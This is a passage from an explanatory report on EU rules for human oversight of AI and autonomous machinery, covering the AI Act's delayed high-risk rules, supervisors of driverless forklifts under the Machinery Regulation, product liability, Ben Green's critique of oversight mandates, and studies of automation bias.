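The same 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for safety components under Annex I. As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 or 26.

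The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged product for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

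One duty about people's competence already applies. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to understand and use AI properly. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies must now "take measures to support" AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### The supervisor of a driverless machine

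The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The regulation creates the role of supervisor of "autonomous mobile machinery", a role much closer to those in earlier sections. Such machinery moves around and performs its own essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Examples are driverless forklifts and weeding robots. The category excludes cars and tractors that have their own approval laws, but the regulation does cover machinery mounted on them.

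An annex to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires the machine, where relevant, to have a supervisory function through which a person can watch it remotely, though not permanently. The supervisor must get a "complete and accurate view" of how the machine is operating and moving in its area, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation has arisen or is about to. The machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive.

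The supervisor can only order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position. Unlike a German technical supervisor, they cannot approve a new manoeuvre to let the machine continue its work. The machine must keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. It must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for it.

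This cautious division of labour makes sense because a supervisor might need five seconds to notice an alert, understand the picture and press stop. A forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time, so the machine itself needs to protect anyone a few metres in front of it.

One badly drafted sentence in the annex allows the three orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting or moving a machine, but read literally, it also prevents the supervisor from stopping a machine whose camera or person detector has failed, when a stop is most urgent. A court would surely avoid that reading, and a machine that loses its video link should arguably stop by itself because its supervisory function is no longer active. Technical standards could remove the doubt by allowing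 a remote stop at any time.

The regulation doesn't set qualifications for supervisors or limit how many machines each may watch. The EU's workplace safety agency explains that the regulation's requirements are aimed at manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers (EU-OSHA, 2025). Employers must train supervisors under national workplace-safety law. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm machinery industry association CEMA, describes the supervisor's role as a "possibility". This fits the regulation's words "where relevant" but understates the rule, because the manufacturer must provide the supervisory function if the risk assessment shows that a field robot needs a supervisor.

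### A driverless forklift under both laws

Suppose a warehouse buys 12 new driverless forklifts in March 2027. Their cameras use machine learning to detect people. One supervisor watches the fleet at night from a control room, and a separate program assigns tasks to workers based on how fast each has worked.

If a driverless forklift stops at a fallen pallet and alerts its supervisor, she can check the video and ask a colleague to clear the aisle. She can then restart the forklift, but she cannot steer it around the pallet. If the fleet is too large for her to get an accurate view of each machine when she needs one, the manufacturer has not met the regulation's standard for that fleet. The standard therefore sets a vague, indirect limit on how many machines one person can supervise.

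| | The forklift's person detector | The program that assigns tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI Act, from 2 December 2027, unless the program was on the market earlier |
| Who must make oversight possible | The manufacturer | The provider, under Article 14 |
| What the overseer can do | Watch, stop, start, or move the forklift to a safe position | Understand, override or stop the program |
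| Who must choose and train the overseer | The employer, under national workplace-safety law | The employer, under Article 26 |

Under the rules in place before July 2026, both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would eventually have applied to a high-risk person detector. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

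EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without removing them, and notes that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. That description is fair for manufacturers, because the list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14, but the list omits Article 26. From 2028, the AI Act will expressly require the warehouse to give authority and support to whoever oversees the task program, but not to the person who oversees the forklifts, even though forklifts can crush someone. Workplace-safety law does require the employer to provide the forklift supervisor with training and a safe workplace. Still, the Commission could usefully require the manufacturer's instructions to specify what training, authority and workload a supervisor needs.

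It is also uncertain which detectors will count as high-risk. The European Union requires independent assessment of safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and exempts software that cannot learn or evolve. A neural network that learned to recognise people before sale and has not changed since could fit either description. If it needs no independent assessment, it is not high-risk, regardless of how many people depend on it.

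### When the software and the supervisor both fail

Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024, determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and it expressly treats software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

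Suppose a visiting lorry driver crouches in an aisle of the warehouse to pick up his keys. A forklift stops, but its software labels him as packaging. The supervisor glances at a dim image, accepts the label and presses start. The forklift crushes the driver's foot, and his losses come to €60,000.

The manufacturer owes the driver the full €60,000. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's mistake also contributed. The driver can probably also claim from the warehouse company under national law, because its employee was careless, but he cannot be compensated twice for the same loss. He does not have to wait for the two companies to resolve how much each should bear. If the manufacturer pays and a court later finds the warehouse company 30 percent responsible, the manufacturer may be able to recover €18,000 from it.

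His own carelessness, by contrast, could reduce his compensation. If he had climbed over a barrier to reach the aisle and a court put 25 percent of the blame on him, the amount could fall to €45,000. A supervisor who misread her screen, walked onto the floor and was hurt could face the same reduction.

The Machinery Regulation makes it hard for the manufacturer to argue that the supervisor's order was the real cause, because the forklift has to perform its safety functions even when a supervisor gives it an order. If the driver shows that the forklift failed to do so, the court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer's position would be much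 stronger if the warehouse had disabled the detector.

The 1985 directive also contained the rule about third parties, but the rule deserves more attention now that so many products come with a human overseer. For physical injuries, it prevents a manufacturer from using the overseer as a moral crumple zone, at least in relation to the victim.

However, the directive covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because an official approved a bad recommendation usually cannot claim under it, even though much of Annex III concerns such decisions. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people harmed by AI prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

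### Ben Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against laws that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input.

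His first objection rests on evidence that people defer to algorithms too much, judge the quality of individual recommendations poorly, and sometimes override them in ways that increase racial disparities. Explanations from the software have not reliably solved these problems. Most of the policies assumed that people could provide effective oversight and did not require anyone to check.

His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, attention shifts to the official who failed to correct it, and away from the vendor that built it and the managers who bought it.

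Green would first place duties on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

### What the experiments found

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists in Germany for over-reliance on AI. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each image came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. These ratings were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

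| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These effects are large for people who read such images professionally. Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In such cases, two inexperienced readers checking each image independently would both be wrong about 64 percent of the time, so a two-person rule would be a poor remedy for bias this strong.

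Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The group given sound advice throughout scored 84.9 percent, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The result is discouraging for Article 4 and the clause on automation bias, since few employers will give staff 20 hours of training.

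Neither experiment compared people who had bad advice with people who had none, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice. Participants also knew that no patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful than they are at work.

### Replies to Green

The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This weakens the idea that officials defer to algorithms more than to people. The finding is less reassuring about oversight, because someone who defers equally to every adviser still misses the algorithm's mistakes.

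Interface design can also reduce over-reliance on AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on a decision task and found that they over-relied less when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Explanations alone helped less. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a provider that competes on ease of use has a reason to avoid them.

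In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. The trial shows that Green's demand for evidence is practical, although it measured the whole arrangement and so doesn't show that individual radiologists resisted bad suggestions.

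The AI Act arguably does more than many of the policies Green reviewed. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy standards, and Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for the risks that remain after these measures. Fines fall on the provider and the deployer. This partly answers the objection about blame, although employers can still dismiss overseers and prosecutors can still charge them under national law.

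The Act addresses the empirical objection much less well. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, and Article 14 does not expressly require a trial in which typical overseers face typical errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. An overseer who is worse at the task than the system may therefore make its decisions worse by intervening.

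The word "effectively" in Article 14 lets the Commission and the standards bodies demand proof that human oversight works. Airport security software already tests screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and checking whether they notice. A deployer could similarly test the people overseeing benefit decisions or face matches by mixing known errors into their normal workload and recording how many they catch. If they catch only one in five, the deployer should give them more time, change the interface or stop using the system.
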